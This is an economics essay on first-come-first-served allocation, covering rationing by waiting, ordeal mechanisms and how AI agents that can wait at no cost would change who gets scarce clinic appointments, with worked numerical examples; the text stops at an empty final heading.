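# First-come-first-served allocation when AI agents can wait at no cost

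## What first come, first served takes for granted

Under first come, first served, whoever controls a scarce good fills claims in the order they arrive until nothing is left. Specialists in queueing theory, the mathematical study of waiting lines, call this "first in, first out". *Optimal Queue Design* (Che and Tercieux, 2023) describes it as the oldest and by far the most common way of ordering a queue. Some services instead pick the next person at random, and a few economists have proposed serving the latest arrival first.

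Lawmakers have long relied on the rule. The US Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required operators to transmit messages in the order they received them, except for government dispatches. In *Queues in Law*, Perry and Zarsky start from that statute and find the same principle in BP's compensation fund for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and in the old property rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever takes it first. They argue that no single set of justifications covers all these uses.

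An allocator is the body that sets the rule and hands out the good, such as a clinic or a box office. Often it cannot or will not allocate by price. For instance, IPP's *Allocation of online appointments* (2021), a policy brief on booking systems, explains that public offices give appointments away free so that everyone has equal access to the service. Order of arrival is then a convenient substitute for price. The philosophers John and Millum list its practical merits in *First Come, First Served?* (2020). The allocator can start as soon as one person turns up, whereas a lottery requires a list of everybody who might want the good. Strangers at a buffet form a line without instructions. And a person who can see the line can judge whether joining it is worth the trouble.

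### Four forms of queue

The waiting cost is the time, attention and effort a claimant gives up to claim early enough. It differs among the common forms of queue, as does whatever limits each person to one place.

People who wait in a physical line spend hours on their feet. John and Millum quote Stuart Corbridge's account of tribal women in rural eastern India who stood for hours in sun or rain outside government offices, and who sometimes refused to go for lunch in case they lost their place. Nobody needs to check such a line for duplicate claims (extra claims made for the same person or under an invented name), because a person can stand in only one spot. A claimant can pay someone else to stand there, but that person still spends the hours.

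In a timed release, the allocator opens a batch of places to everyone at one announced moment, such as 9:00 for a ticket sale, so turning up on the page at 7:00 gains nothing. The claimant has to be free at 9:00, with the page open and her details ready, and then act quickly. This is much easier for an office worker than for a bus driver in the middle of his route. John and Millum give an offline example in which people leaving a meeting room get tea from a table outside in the order they come through the door. They consider this fair because the organiser doesn't know beforehand who will sit near the exit. On a website, nobody can count people by sight, so the limit of one place per person must be enforced through an account, a name on the booking or an identity check at the counter.

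Transplant programmes and housing offices keep standing waiting lists. A person joins once and gets on with her life while her place moves up. The application takes some effort, and she then waits months without the kidney or the flat. The waitlist model in *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) separates the effort from the delay. Each option on its menu combines an up-front toll, a waiting time and a probability of receiving the good at the end. This separation is useful for thinking about software, because a program can fill in a form for someone but cannot bear the delay for her. Duplicate claims are hard to make when each name on the list is tied to a medical file or a tenancy record.

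Such lists also raise the question of when waiting starts, which is easy to overlook in a physical line. John and Millum point out that in intensive care, the "first" patient could be the first to fall ill, reach the hospital or receive a diagnosis. Each reading gives a different order. Since they don't think arrival time matters in itself, they let the allocator choose the starting point that does best on efficiency, equality and fairness.

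Once every appointment is booked, people look for cancellations. When somebody gives up an appointment, the slot reappears on the booking page without notice, and the next visitor takes it. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes public booking sites that work this way. People have to check the page repeatedly, and most of their visits produce nothing. The formal limit is one booking per name, as in a timed release, but in practice much of the limit comes from how often people are willing to reload the page.

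### The unstated condition

All these queues depend on an unwritten condition. Each early claim must require a person to give something up, and the sacrifice must be similar enough from one claimant to the next for people to accept order of arrival as a tie-break. A tie-break decides between people whose claims are otherwise about equal.

First come, first served assumes that waiting is a burden and that the burden is similar for everyone. Either assumption can fail without the other. The burden deters people with little interest and makes it tiresome to claim twice, so waiting acts somewhat like a price. When the burden is similar for everyone, the order of arrival doesn't become a ranking by some unrelated advantage, such as free mornings or a fast connection.

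John and Millum come close to stating the assumption that candidates are similar. They write that first come, first served seems justified to the extent that candidates have roughly equal claims and are "equally well positioned to compete for spots in the queue". In their view, waiting does not in itself give anyone a claim. In their example, the US government announces a scarce supply of the flu drug Tamiflu and promises to settle the distribution criteria by the end of the week. Frightened people start queueing outside the dispensary at once. John and Millum doubt that these people have gained any claim to the drug by queueing, or that the government must give their waiting any weight.

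Their fairness argument holds even if joining the queue takes almost no time or effort. When people leave a meeting to fetch tea, the order they arrive in is fair as long as nobody could have predicted it. Their efficiency argument does depend on effort. They draw on Perry and Zarsky's suggestion that someone who arrived earlier probably tried harder, and that effort is a rough sign of how much a person expects to benefit. They add that this sign is misleading if some people can reach the queue more easily than others. A tool that lets only some claimants arrive early without effort therefore damages both arguments, because it makes the order predictable and means that arriving early is no longer a sign of effort.

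Theorists often assume that people who wait for themselves all have the same waiting cost. In Che and Tercieux's model, which is standard in this respect, a person served after waiting a time *t* has a payoff of *V* − *C* · *t*, where the value of the service, *V*, and the cost of each unit of waiting, *C*, are the same for everyone. The model in *Prices vs. Quantities* (2026) allows the cost of an hour to differ from person to person. Its allocator knows how willingness to wait varies across the population and what waiting costs on average, but not how the two are related. If that allocator guards against the worst case, its best policy is to hand out the good at random and make nobody wait. This result shows how much the case for queueing depends on knowing something about people's costs, but because it assumes extreme caution, it does not show that every real queue should be abolished.

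Evidence from daily life suggests that rich and poor people wait roughly similar amounts, though the poor wait somewhat more. Holt and Vinopal (2023), in *Examining inequality in the time cost of waiting*, used time diaries from a nationally representative American survey. On an average day, low-income people were one percentage point more likely than high-income people to wait for basic services, and when they did wait, they waited 12 minutes longer. Hall and Thiele, in *A comment on "Examining Inequality in the Time Cost of Waiting"*, reproduced the main claims but found coding errors and questioned how robust some of the results were. Holt and Vinopal (2025), in *Response to Replication of Examining Inequality in the Time Cost of Waiting*, conceded that an error with missing income data had made their sample too large. They maintained that the corrections barely change the estimates, and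 that the remaining sensitivity comes mostly from a wider definition of waiting that includes leisure and entertainment.

The gap is probably real despite the dispute, but it is measured in minutes and doesn't show what a lost minute costs an hourly worker. Allocators have tolerated differences of this size, but a claimant who gives up almost nothing by waiting is much harder to reconcile with the condition.

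### Patience, speed and multiplication

An unaided claimant is a person who competes for a place without automated help. Software can outdo an unaided claimant by waiting longer, acting faster or making many claims at once, and a program may have any one of these advantages without the others.

Patience means that a program can watch for places all day and all night. Humans can do this too, but with much more effort. *Black market for appointments* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version of Hakimov and colleagues' study, mentions scalpers (people who take places in order to resell them) who monitor websites "around the clock", as well as scalpers who use bots. Patience helps most in getting cancelled places, and an allocator cannot remove this advantage by keeping the release time secret. Hakimov and colleagues note that secrecy can even help scalpers,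 because their monitoring software detects a new slot before anyone else notices it.

Speed is the ability to claim a slot within a fraction of a second, and it decides who gets one when slots are released at a set time. Hakimov told the American Economic Association that digital booking had made speed a new concern because "robots are much faster than humans". A program that only sends an alert to its owner's phone has patience but not speed, since the owner must still open the page and book. A form-filler that a person starts by hand at 9:00 is fast, but it does none of the waiting.

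Multiplication is the ability to make many claims. Scalpers on public booking sites fill the calendar under fake names, according to Hakimov and colleagues. An identity check at the appointment doesn't stop them, because a scalper who finds a customer cancels the fake booking and instantly rebooks the slot in the customer's real name. This takes speed as well as multiplication, since somebody else might otherwise book the reopened slot first.

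An allocator that wants to respond has to know which advantage it faces. Hakimov and colleagues warn that if bookings require no identification, a scalper can flood even a system that doesn't reward speed. But a strict identity check won't stop an honest customer from using a program to make one claim, in her own name, half a second after the release.

Until recently few ordinary customers had a booking script. Such a script is code written for a particular site, and it may stop working when the site's designers move a button it uses. Its user must know how to program or pay someone who does. In the cases that Hakimov and colleagues describe, the software belonged to firms that resold the places.

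An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for a person, such as watching a website and booking an appointment. The user types an instruction in everyday language, for example to get the earliest morning appointment at a certain clinic, and the agent works out which pages to open and what to enter. Because this takes no programming, anyone who can describe an errand could use an agent. An agent can wait as long and act as fast as a script. Whether it also makes multiple claims depends on what its user wants and what its developer allows.

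Someone who waits through an agent may still have to pay a fee or answer a question, such as whether Thursday at 7:40 would do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats the attention of the people who oversee agents as a scarce resource, and studies when an agent should interrupt its user, search for the answer itself or carry on with other work. But one question about a booking takes a minute of the user's attention whether the agent has watched the page for an hour or a week. The user therefore spends almost no time or effort on each further hour of watching, which is what holds back claimants without an agent.

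### A clinic with 100 appointments

To compare rules numerically, suppose a clinic releases 100 free appointments each Monday at 9:00, and 400 people want one. A person's value for an appointment is the most she would give up to get it, in money or time. These values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars, so 100 people value an appointment at between 0 and 25 dollars, another 100 at between 25 and 50, and so on. Each person can use only one appointment, and the clinic doesn't know anyone's value.

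In the clinic example, everyone's time is worth 20 dollars an hour. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar figure from field experiments, roughly 19 dollars an hour, which is about equal to the median wage after tax. Real people's hours differ in value, but using the same figure for everyone makes waiting costs equal before any software arrives, so any later inequality in those costs must come from the software.

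The measure for comparing rules is net surplus, which is the value the winners get from their appointments minus what all 400 people spent competing for them, including all the time spent by those who didn't get one. Dollars are a crude measure of medical need, since a poor patient may be able to give up little for an appointment she needs badly. A real clinic would want to know about need as well.

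## How waiting acts as a price, and whom it selects

When a clinic charges nothing, more people want appointments than it can serve, so something other than money has to determine who gets one. Barzel (1974), in *A Theory of Rationing by Waiting*, explained how waiting can do this. When a government or an office keeps a good's price below the level at which supply would meet demand, people who would pay more cannot offer money, so they offer time by arriving early. Others who want the good just as much then have to arrive even earlier. Arrival times stop moving earlier once the last person to get the good is indifferent between waiting and leaving.

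At that point, the time this last person spends waiting is worth exactly as much to her as the good. *Queuing Lines and Lists*, Clemson University lecture notes on Barzel's article, derives the length of the wait from this equality. If an hour is worth the same amount *w* to everyone, and *P* is the money price that would have matched demand to supply, everybody waits *P* / *w* hours.

Each person's decision follows the same logic. Someone who values the good at *v*, and whose time costs her *w* an hour, joins a line of *t* hours if

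*v* ≥ *w* · *t*

A person who values a good at 60 dollars and her time at 20 dollars an hour will wait up to three hours if she is sure of getting the good. With only an even chance of getting it, she will wait at most an hour and a half.

According to the theory, if the supply is fixed, a faster counter makes the line longer without shortening the wait. More people can pass the counter in the same time, but each still has to wait long enough to deter everyone the supply won't cover. Making the wait more comfortable doesn't help either, because people come earlier. If putting out chairs, for example, made an hour in line half as unpleasant for everyone, the wait would double.

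*Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* tests a version of this idea using the timing and location of more than 73,000 homestead claims from the rushes, in which thousands of settlers raced to claim plots of land. Settlers raced faster where the land was better and where racing was easier. The extra racing in easier places used up what the settlers would otherwise have saved.

### The clinic with a line at its door

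Suppose the clinic hands out its 100 free appointments at the door at 9:00 on Monday, and nobody has any software. Of the 400 people who want an appointment, exactly 100 value it at 75 dollars or more, so the wait must cost 75 dollars to put off the other 300. At 20 dollars an hour, that is a wait of 3.75 hours, so the line forms at 5:15 in the morning.

The patients in the queue value their appointments at 87.50 dollars on average, or 8,750 dollars in total. Together they spend 375 hours waiting, which costs them 7,500 dollars and leaves a net surplus of 1,250 dollars. A patient who values an appointment at 100 dollars gains 25 dollars, and one who values it at 75 dollars gains nothing.

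If the clinic had charged 75 dollars instead, the same 100 people would have come and been no worse off, and the clinic would have had 7,500 dollars to spend on nurses. When people wait instead, nobody receives the hours they give up. Economists call this rent dissipation, meaning that the effort people put into competing for a good uses up its surplus value. *Cued to Queue* (Hirsch and Tang, 2025) classes queues among "money-burning" mechanisms for the same reason.

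Waiting wastes time, but it also screens the claimants, because only those who value an appointment enough will wait for it. The 100 people who want an appointment most get one, although the clinic never asks anybody how much they want it. Whether this is worth 7,500 dollars of lost time depends on how well a less wasteful rule, such as a random draw, would do.

More appointments shorten the wait, but they don't always reduce the total amount of waiting:

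| Appointments | Wait for each person | Value to winners | Cost of waiting | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.75 hours | $8,750 | $7,500 | $1,250 |
| 200 | 2.5 hours | $15,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 300 | 1.25 hours | $18,750 | $7,500 | $11,250 |
| 400 | none | $20,000 | none | $20,000 |

If the clinic doubled its appointments to 200, each patient would wait 75 minutes less, but twice as many people would wait, so total waiting time would rise by a third. The net surplus would quadruple, but a manager who looked only at total waiting time might think the expansion had failed.

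### Arrival times as bids

In the calculation above, everyone knows that the line will form at 5:15. Real claimants have to guess when to arrive, because they don't know how badly the others want the good. *Waiting-line auctions* (Holt and Sherman, 1982) treats each claimant's arrival time as a bid. Someone who arrives earlier offers more time and has a better chance of winning.

Hirsch and Tang credit earlier work with showing that some queues resemble a Dutch auction, where the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. At a clinic door, the price is the time left until 9:00. Someone who joins at 4:00 waits five hours, but by 6:00 the price has fallen to three. Anyone who holds out for a shorter wait risks finding the line full.

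In Hirsch and Tang's model, *n* people compete for *k* copies of a good, with *k* smaller than *n*. Each person values a copy at *v* hours of waiting. Someone who joins the line *t* hours before the release and gets a copy gains *v* − *t*, and someone who fails to get in gains nothing. Joining *v* hours early would leave even a winner with no gain, so each person joins somewhat later, weighing the hours saved against the risk of missing out. If nobody learns anything about the line while deciding when to join, people with higher values join earlier, and the *k* people with the highest values get the copies.

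The auction gives almost the same answer for the clinic as Barzel's theory. Under the standard revenue equivalence result, winners pay on average what they would pay if the price were the highest losing value. With 400 people and 100 appointments, this is the 101st highest value, or about 75 dollars. The keenest patient would arrive at 5:15, and nearly all the other winners would arrive within about the next five minutes.

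Hirsch and Tang then ask what happens when people learn how long the line is. In their running example, a food pantry will give out 50 parcels at noon. If people hear at 11:00 that 45 others are already in line, many who had planned to come later rush over immediately. More arrive than there are parcels left, and chance determines who gets one. Some parcels therefore go to people who want them less, but people also spend less time in line.

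Which effect is larger depends on how values are distributed. News that can set off such a rush raises total surplus when values are spread evenly, as in the clinic example, but lowers it when a few people have exceptionally high values, because finding those people then matters more than saving everyone's time.

The basic model also assumes that people who lose spend nothing, like the 300 people who stay at home in the clinic example. In reality some of them would take a bus to the clinic and find the line full. If 100 people each spent 5 dollars this way, net surplus would drop from 1,250 to 750 dollars. Hirsch and Tang, who also study such entry costs, find that when very high values are common enough, the allocator does best to announce only that the queue is full.

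### Gasoline lines in the 1970s

Deacon and Sonstelie (1989), in *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting*, estimated these losses for gasoline under American price controls. They compared the cost of rationing with the rent, which here means the money that a price ceiling moves from suppliers to consumers. In the clinic example, the rent is 75 dollars for each of 100 appointments, and waiting uses up all of it. For gasoline, they estimated that competition among drivers used up 116 percent of the rent.

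The loss can exceed 100 percent because drivers, unlike the clinic's patients, choose how much to take each time. A driver waits just as long to buy five gallons as to buy fifteen, so she buys more per visit and visits less often. Buying in bulk adds its own losses. Parish (1981), in *Economic Analysis of Non-Price Rationing with Particular Reference to Petrol*, points out that most motorists can store only a tankful. Storing more requires drums and pumps, which cost money and are inconvenient.

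An invented example shows how the total can pass 100 percent. Suppose the ceiling keeps gasoline 50 cents a gallon below the market-clearing price, and a driver uses ten gallons a week. The ceiling saves her $5, but the line grows until waiting costs her about 50 cents a gallon, which cancels the saving. If buying more at a time costs her another 80 cents in storage and bother, she has lost the equivalent of $5.80, or 116 percent of what the ceiling saved her. She still queues because she would otherwise have no fuel, and the gasoline that gets her to work is worth far more to her than it costs.

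Such an estimate depends on what an hour in a gasoline line is worth, which nobody observes directly. But even a much lower figure would mean that drivers kept little of the money the price ceiling was supposed to save them.

Parish lists three main costs of rationing without prices: running and enforcing the scheme, the time and trouble it takes people to get the good, and sending the good to the wrong places or people. *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets* (Frech and Lee, 1987) estimates the welfare cost of misallocation between markets in the gasoline crises of 1973–74 and 1979. People in any one line can't see this kind of misallocation. If drivers wait an hour in one town and ten minutes in the next, a tanker would do more good in the first town, but waiting in line does nothing to send it there.

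### Waiting lists work by delay

A waiting list doesn't take up people's hours, so something else has to hold down demand. The Clemson notes set out a model by Lindsay and Feigenbaum in which people value a service less the later they get it. A person joins if

*V* · e^(−*g* · *t*) ≥ *c*

where *V* is the value of getting the service today, *g* is the rate at which that value shrinks, *t* is the expected delay and *c* is the cost of signing up. Suppose that the value shrinks by about 5 percent a week and signing up costs 10 dollars' worth of effort. Somebody who would value the service at 100 dollars today will join a list of up to 46 weeks. Somebody who would value it at 20 dollars gives up if the list is longer than about 14 weeks.

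In the model, a health service that increases its capacity can end up with a longer waiting list. Treating more people each week shortens the wait, which encourages more people to sign up. If a clinic treats 10 people a week and each waits 20 weeks, 200 people are on the list. If it raises its capacity to 15 a week and the wait settles at 16 weeks, there are 240.

Patients on a waiting list lose part of the treatment's value instead of hours in a line. Lindsay and Feigenbaum's model assumes that this value decays at the same rate for everyone, but in practice the rate varies. Somebody with an acute problem may get little from an appointment in four months, while a person with a stable complaint can wait without losing much. A list that relies on delay alone therefore tends to keep patients whose problems are not urgent, which is why many medical lists also rank people by need.

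### When an hour costs some people less

The case for the clinic's line assumes that everyone's time is worth 20 dollars an hour. If the value of time differs between people, the condition *v* ≥ *w* · *t* selects those with the highest *v* / *w*, the number of hours a person would be willing to give up, rather than those with the highest *v*. The clinic can't tell whether someone has a high *v* / *w* because she wants the good badly or because her time is worth little.

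Suppose that an hour costs half of the 400 people 16 dollars and the other half 24 dollars. The average is still 20 dollars, and values in each half are spread evenly from 0 to 100 dollars as before. The wait is again 3.75 hours, which costs each person in the first group 60 dollars and each person in the second 90 dollars. The wait is worthwhile for 80 people in the first group but only 20 in the second. A man in the first group who values an appointment at 62 dollars therefore gets one, while a woman in the second who values it at 85 dollars stays at home.

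The winners now value their appointments at 8,300 dollars in total, down from 8,750, because waiting sorts people less accurately. But the cost of waiting has fallen from 7,500 to 6,600 dollars, since most of the people in line have low hourly waiting costs. Net surplus rises from 1,250 to 1,700 dollars, of which 1,600 dollars goes to the group with low waiting costs. So the total may look good even though one group gets nearly all the benefit. Hirsch and Tang similarly warn that their own model can include unequal waiting costs by restating each person's value per hour, but that its conclusions about total welfare then change.

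Queues do not necessarily favour the poor, although people often assume they do because poor people's time is cheaper. An hour of waiting costs a surgeon more in wages than it costs a cleaner, but the surgeon may also be willing to pay much more for the good. Suppose one person earns twice as much as another, and an hour costs her twice as much. She will wait longer if she values the good more than twice as much as the other person does. According to the Clemson notes, this happens when demand for the good responds more strongly to income than to price. A line for tickets to an opera premiere, for example, could be full of well-off people.

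*Allocation of goods through non-price mechanisms* estimates demand in a market where waiting times adjusted to balance supply and demand, much as prices would. Consumers responded to longer waits about as strongly as one would expect them to respond to higher prices, which supports Barzel's basic idea that waiting acts as a price. But rationing by willingness to wait did not necessarily get the goods to the poor.

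Willingness to wait is also a poor guide to medical need. A patient with severe back pain may need an appointment more than anyone else but be unable to stand for 3.75 hours. Her pain raises both *v* and *w*, and it can easily raise *w* more.

### The case for deliberate ordeals

Some economists have defended waiting and similar burdens as a way to identify the people a programme is meant to help. Nichols and Zeckhauser made the best-known case in 1982. They use "ordeal" to mean a burden that the state places on applicants and that produces nothing useful in itself. Well-off people earn more per hour, so a requirement that takes time costs them more and is more likely to deter them.

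Suppose that a state offers a grant of 100 dollars but can't tell who is poor, so it requires applicants to spend six hours in an office. Six hours are worth 60 dollars to someone who earns 10 dollars an hour and 180 dollars to someone who earns 30, so only the first applies. She gains only 40 dollars from a grant that cost the state 100, but the state no longer pays people who don't need the money. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that this saving could outweigh the wasted time.

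Governments have used burdens of this kind for decades. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of manual labour, which the Works Progress Administration required in the United States during the Depression and India's rural employment guarantee requires today. Some food programmes offer low-quality food so that people who can afford better won't want it. Parish mentions national parks that close roads to certain campsites to keep out less dedicated visitors.

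The argument depends on the ordeal being harder on the rich, and several things can reverse this. Alatas and colleagues consider an office that moves farther away. A poor applicant walks there and a richer one takes the bus, so each extra kilometre takes the poor applicant longer and can burden her more, even though her hour is worth less. An earlier version of the study, *Ordeal Mechanisms In Targeting*, adds that the same hour may cause a poor person more hardship even if it costs a rich person more money. A long form takes concentration and reading skill as well as time, and the people who most need help may have the least of these.

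### Applying for cash in Indonesia

Alatas and colleagues tested an ordeal in an Indonesian cash-transfer programme for very poor families with children or a pregnant woman. The programme paid an average of about 130 dollars a year for up to six years. Officials couldn't observe how much a household consumed, so they estimated it from about 30 easily visible facts, such as the roof material and whether the family owned a motorbike.

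The researchers randomly divided 400 villages into two equal groups. In one group, officials followed their usual procedure of listing households that might be poor, visiting them at home and enrolling those that passed the asset test. In the other group, households that wanted the money had to travel to a registration site, wait in line and take the same test. Applying cost a household only about $1.70 in time and money on average.

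Even this small burden separated richer from poorer households. Of households at the 5th percentile of consumption, 61 percent applied, compared with 39 percent in the middle and 10 percent at the 95th percentile. In the villages where people had to apply, 16 percent of the very poorest households received the money, compared with 7 percent under the usual procedure. In the richer half of the population, where nobody should have qualified, 1 percent received it in the villages where people had to apply and 2.5 percent under the usual procedure.

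Beneficiaries in the application villages were poorer, consuming 21 percent less than those in the other villages. This estimate rests on only 159 households, and it shrinks to 11 percent and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare villages within the same local area. With 745 more beneficiaries from a later survey, the difference is 18 or 19 percent and statistically significant. The evidence that applicants were poorer is therefore fairly strong, but the ordeal still left out most of the very poorest households. About two in five of these households didn't apply, and 84 percent of the very poorest didn't receive the money.

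The reason for the improvement matters more for queues than its size. The decision to apply depends on a condition much like the one for joining a line:

*p* · *b* ≥ *w* · *t*

Here *b* is the benefit and *p* is the chance of passing the asset test. Nichols and Zeckhauser's argument relies on differences in *w*, but Alatas and colleagues fitted a model to their data and found that most of the sorting came from differences in *p*. A household with median consumption had a 3.6 percent chance of getting the money, so it had little reason to spend even a morning on an application. Organisers had also held village meetings to explain that the programme was for the very poor, and richer families could guess that they would fail the test.

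A second experiment inside the first supports this reading. The researchers randomly placed some registration sites close to applicants and others farther away. The longer trip reduced applications, but it didn't deter the rich any more than the poor.

### Closing disability offices in the United States

Hassle had the opposite effect in American disability programmes. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied 118 closings of Social Security field offices since 2000. Staff at these offices help people complete long forms and gather medical records, but other officials decide whether an applicant is disabled. A closing therefore makes applying harder but leaves the medical test unchanged.

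Deshpande and Li compared areas that had just lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs more than two years later, because offices don't close at random and a simple comparison with the rest of the country could mislead. They found no sign that anything about an area predicted when its office would close, and applications in the two groups had moved in parallel before the first group's offices closed.

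After a closing, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10 percent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent, so the average application was about 7 percent less likely to succeed (0.84/0.90 ≈ 0.93). Deshpande and Li compare these two declines to test targeting. If the hassle had mainly put off people with weak claims, awards would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

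The people who gave up were mostly in the middle of the range of severity. Applications fell by 34 percent among people whose claims officials typically reject at first and grant on appeal, and by 17 percent in the next most severe group. They fell by only 5 percent in the least severe group and 3 percent in the most severe. Applications fell by 14 percent among people who hadn't finished high school and by 5 percent among college graduates.

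Deshpande and Li attribute only 4 percent of the fall in applications to longer drives, and 54 percent to congestion at the remaining offices. Yet the average wait for a visitor who walked in rose by less than five minutes, and the average processing time by about three and a half days. Lost time alone would explain the result only if these applicants, many of whom had earned very little, valued an hour at about 100 dollars. It seems more likely that they lost something besides time, such as the help they needed with the forms.

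The verdict depends on who counts as deserving. Deshpande and Li count an application as deserving if the current system would eventually approve it, and estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 dollars for every dollar of benefit. If only the most severely disabled people should receive payments, the benefits of the closings slightly exceed the costs, because the closings rarely discouraged those people from applying. But that would be a much stricter programme than the one the government runs.

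A similar result to Indonesia's has been found in a rich country, the United States. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment there by Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, who offered people help in applying for food assistance. The help brought in recipients who were healthier and qualified for smaller payments, so the hassle of applying had been keeping out people with less need. The effect of an ordeal depends on what it requires and who finds that hardest to provide, so it has to be checked for each programme.

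The Indonesian findings are less encouraging for an ordinary first-come line because officials there tested applicants after the wait, and richer people stayed away expecting to fail. A clinic that serves whoever arrives first has no such test. Everyone who comes early enough gets an appointment, so *p* is the same for rich and poor, and the line can sort people only by how much they want the appointment and how little they give up by waiting.

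## What changes when some claimants wait for free

In economics, a transaction cost is the effort of arranging an exchange, such as finding a seller or comparing offers. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents will cut these costs dramatically. They point out that agents are limited by computing power but hardly by time, and give the example of an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027.

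In a queue, who gets the good depends on how burdensome each person finds waiting, so removing that burden for some people changes the result for everyone else. When people shop for insurance, by contrast, making the search easier for one person usually doesn't hurt the others.

Suppose the clinic moves its Monday line to a website. People can join from 21:00 on Sunday, and at 9:00 on Monday the site hands out the 100 appointments in the order people joined. People in line must answer a prompt every few minutes or lose their place. A claimant without an agent has to stay at her screen, so she gives up as much time as she did at the door. A claimant with an agent can sleep while it answers the prompts for her.

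### Sixty people with agents

Suppose first that 60 of the 400 people have agents, and that these 60 value appointments as much as the others do. Their agents all join at 21:00. To match them, an unaided claimant would have to sit up for 12 hours, which would cost her 240 dollars, so nobody tries. All 60 agent users get appointments, even those who barely want one. They value an appointment at 50 dollars on average, or 3,000 dollars in total, and they spend nothing on waiting.

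The other 340 people compete for the remaining 40 appointments. If they know from earlier weeks how many are left, the wait must now put off all but the keenest 40 of them:

- 40 / 340 ≈ 11.8 percent of the unaided claimants can get an appointment.
- The last of them values it at 100 × (1 − 0.118) ≈ 88.24 dollars.
- At 20 dollars an hour, the wait is 88.24 / 20 ≈ 4.4 hours.

The unaided line therefore forms at about 4:35 in the morning instead of 5:15. The 40 people in it value their appointments at about 3,765 dollars in total and spend time worth about 3,530 dollars waiting, so their net surplus is about 235 dollars. When everyone waited in person, the same 340 people had a net surplus of about 1,060 dollars (340/400 of 1,250).

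Two groups of unaided claimants bear this loss. About 45 who would have got an appointment under the old line now get none. The 40 who still get one wait about 40 minutes longer, which costs each of them 13 dollars.

Yet total net surplus rises from 1,250 to about 3,235 dollars. The appointments go to people who value them less, which loses about 1,985 dollars of value, but people spend about 3,970 dollars less on waiting. Every unaided claimant who used to gain from the clinic's line is now worse off, even though agents improved the line judging by the total alone.

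The same calculation works for any number of agent users, *m*, up to 100. The wait for everyone else, in hours, is

1,500 / (400 − *m*)

and the table gives the results. The average gain includes the unaided claimants who get nothing.

| People with agents | Appointments left for others | Wait for others | Average gain per unaided claimant | Total net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.75 hours | $3.13 | $1,250 |
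| 20 | 80 | 3.95 hours | $2.22 | $1,842 |
| 40 | 60 | 4.17 hours | $1.39 | $2,500 |
| 60 | 40 | 4.41 hours | $0.69 | $3,235 |
| 80 | 20 | 4.69 hours | $0.20 | $4,063 |
| 100 | 0 | no places | $0 | $5,000 |

An agent user gains 50 dollars on average in every row. Even someone who values an appointment at only 10 dollars gains 10 dollars with an agent and nothing without one. So unless agents are expensive or hard to use, more people will get them, and each new user makes the line worse for those who still wait in person.

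The rise in the total fits Suen's (1989) argument in *Rationing and Rent Dissipation in the Presence of Heterogeneous Individuals* that, under certain conditions, a wider spread of time costs reduces rent dissipation. Anyone who values their time less than the last person to get a place does gives up less by waiting equally long, and gains the difference. Agents save time overall because only some people have them. If a tool, or chairs at the clinic, halved everyone's waiting cost, the wait would double and nothing would be saved.

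### Who has the agents

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that having an agent is unrelated to how much a person values an appointment. If instead the 60 people with agents are the ones who value an appointment most, all of them would have waited in person and got one anyway. The other 340 still compete for 40 appointments and wait 3.75 hours, and their combined net surplus is 200 dollars with or without the agents. Nobody is worse off, and the total surplus rises to 5,750 dollars because 60 people no longer have to wait in person.

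Now suppose the agents belong to the 60 people who want an appointment least, none of whom values it at more than 15 dollars. They take 60 appointments that are worth a total of 450 dollars to them. The others wait 4.5 hours for the remaining 40 and have a net surplus of 200 dollars, down from 1,250. The total surplus falls to 650 dollars, about half of what it was without agents.

So unaided claimants lose when agents bring in people who would otherwise have stayed home. The total can also fall, but only if those newcomers value the appointment very little. If none of the agent users would have waited in person, the total rises only if they value an appointment at more than 17.50 dollars on average.

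Who ends up with agents will depend partly on what agents cost. If people had to pay 30 dollars for an agent that could only book clinic appointments, those with little interest in an appointment wouldn't buy it, so the fee would screen out some of the people the wait used to screen out. But Shahidi and colleagues expect that providers may offer agents free with advertising, or bundle them with phones and other products. Someone whose phone came with an agent has it for reasons unrelated to the clinic, so it is fairly reasonable to assume no relationship between having an agent and wanting an appointment. Having an agent could still be related to need, however. If older or sicker patients are slower to take up agents, the people the clinic most wants to see will be over-represented among those who wait in person.

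Agents also change which income groups a queue favours. Sah's *Queues, Rations, and Market* (1987) compares ways of distributing a scarce good. In its model, the total cost to each person in a queue is the money price plus the waiting time multiplied by her wage. A person with a low enough wage is therefore better off with a queue than with an ordinary market, where the money price is higher. An agent removes the waiting cost for anyone who has one, whatever they earn, so a surgeon with an agent pays less in total than a low-wage person who queues in person.

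### More agents than appointments

Once more than 100 people have agents, people without them get no appointments. Suppose 160 people have agents. At 21:00 on Sunday, all 160 agents try to join the line at once, and the first 100 to get through take every appointment. The 240 people without agents can't improve their chances, no matter what time of night they get up.

Unaided claimants lose even more if they don't know the line is already full. Suppose the site doesn't show this, and 40 people who remember last month's wait start waiting at 4:35 as usual. Together they lose about 176 hours, worth 3,530 dollars, and get no appointments. The agent users' appointments are worth an average of 5,000 dollars in total, so this mistake alone would cut the net surplus to about 1,470 dollars, close to what it was before anyone had an agent. A clinic can prevent such losses cheaply by showing how many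 places are left.

Patience no longer gives one agent user an advantage over another, because all their agents can wait indefinitely. Speed decides who wins, and a difference of a few milliseconds may come from how close an agent's servers are to the clinic's or how many steps its software takes to fill in the form. If all 160 agents are equally fast on average, each user has a 62.5 percent chance of winning (100/160).

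Suppose a provider then offers a faster plan. For a woman who values an appointment at 80 dollars, raising her chance from 62.5 percent to near certainty is worth about 30 dollars. The first people to buy the plan do well, but if everyone else buys it too, their chances return to 62.5 percent and they all keep paying, so claiming can cost money even when waiting is free. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that an agent's price could rise with the stakes of the transaction if its performance depends on how much computing power it gets.

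### An agent for everyone

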